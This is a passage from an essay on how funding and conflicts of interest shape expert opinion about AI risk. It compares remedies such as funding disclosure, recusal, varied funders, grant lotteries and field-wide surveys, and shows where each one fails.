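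Readers may also find it hard to disregard a researcher's pay once they know about it. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even when people recognise that it is irrelevant. Anyone able to assess an argument about AI risk would therefore do well to read it before the funding statement.

### Matching remedies to explanations

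A remedy that works against influence can be useless against selection, and the reverse.

| Remedy | What it can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding | Helps readers allow for influence | Readers don't learn whom the funder turned down |
| Recusal (standing aside from a decision) | Removes people who stand to gain from the result | The people who remain may all share one outlook |
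| Varied funders | Supports people with different prior views | Each funder may still influence its own grantees |
| Grant lotteries | Stop a funder choosing among applicants by opinion | Winners may still adopt the funder's views |
| Surveys of a whole field | Recover the original 10 in 100 | They include opinions that money has already changed |

Disclosures are most useful when they are specific. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discloses that some of its recommendations closely match the products of a company called Watertight AI and could expand the market for them, so readers know which recommendations to examine most carefully. A general denial of influence is less useful. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, discloses that some of the companies studied also fund the MIT groups involved, and adds that none of those funders influenced the work. Even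 if that is true, the companies may have chosen to support researchers whose approach they already liked.

People are poor judges of their own bias, so researchers should disclose their ties even when they think those ties didn't matter. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist with this instruction. The checklist covers past funding, free access to models, shares and relatives' jobs, but only where the other party has a financial interest in language models. Researchers wouldn't have to report a grant from a philanthropy with no such interest, so readers would get more help spotting a motive to reassure than a motive to alarm.

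Recusal rules also tend to focus on money. Under the US National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, COI, and Independence*, a committee member has a conflict if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect their finances or those of a spouse or dependent child. The academies must disclose any conflict they can't avoid. On a panel about AI regulation, this rule would probably cover a lab employee's shares, but it would not cover a strong prior opinion. It would have covered Holden Karnofsky's family stake in Anthropic before he worked there.

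Removing people with conflicts of interest can worsen the effects of self-selection. Suppose a panel has four lab employees who put the risk at 10% and four safety grantees who put it at 30%. Recusing the employees because they own shares raises the panel's average from 20% to 30%. This is an improvement if the shares had biased the employees, but if the employees had joined the lab because they were less worried, the panel has lost one side of an honest disagreement. IAP, an international network of science academies, notes that a panel may need someone with a particular view to balance another strongly held view.

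Critics have complained that National Academies panels are unbalanced. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* describes a committee on research with monkeys and other primates, where ten of the 13 members had used animals in research. The academies flagged two members for possible conflicts because they were involved with companies that make alternatives to animal testing, but flagged none of those who made a living from primate research. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, examined 320 scientists on academy panels and found at least 66 with pro-industry positions but only nine with close links to environmental or public interest groups. Both organisations campaign for their own positions, and CSPI decided for itself what counted as pro-industry. But their complaints show why checking members' finances isn't enough to balance a panel.

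Courts could deal with influence by not telling expert witnesses which side had hired them. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* cites a comparison of radiologists in asbestos cases. Those working for plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a supposedly independent panel hired by defence lawyers found them 4.5% of the time. Hiding the client's identity should narrow this gap if the radiologists were trying to please whoever paid them, but would make little difference if the lawyers chose radiologists already known for finding abnormalities or for missing them.

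To reduce selection, a field needs funders who would choose different people. Counting funders can exaggerate their variety. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which discusses how to fund an organisation that would watch for AI escaping human control, warns that safety philanthropists share particular assumptions about AI risk. It also recommends treating company money that comes through an intermediary foundation as cautiously as money that comes directly from the company.

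Having a variety of funders does not guarantee that their influences cancel out. If everyone in a field would have put the risk at 10%, but lab money moves half of them to 5% and safety money moves the other half to 30%, the average becomes 17.5%. Awarding funding by lottery may not remove influence either. Random funding led researchers to the truth in the model described earlier, but the scientists in that model could not change their results to please a funder. A real lottery would give applicants less reason to flatter a funder, since their opinions couldn't affect the draw, but winners might still pick up the funder's views from their new colleagues.

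The most direct way to correct for the misleading unanimity of the ten researchers is to survey the whole field, provided that the survey reaches the other 90. The surveyors must also decide who belongs to the field. If 900 more researchers have never studied the dangers of AI and aren't worried, including them would cut the worried share from 10% to 1% without adding any informed opinions. Leaving them out could also skew the result, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its dangers.
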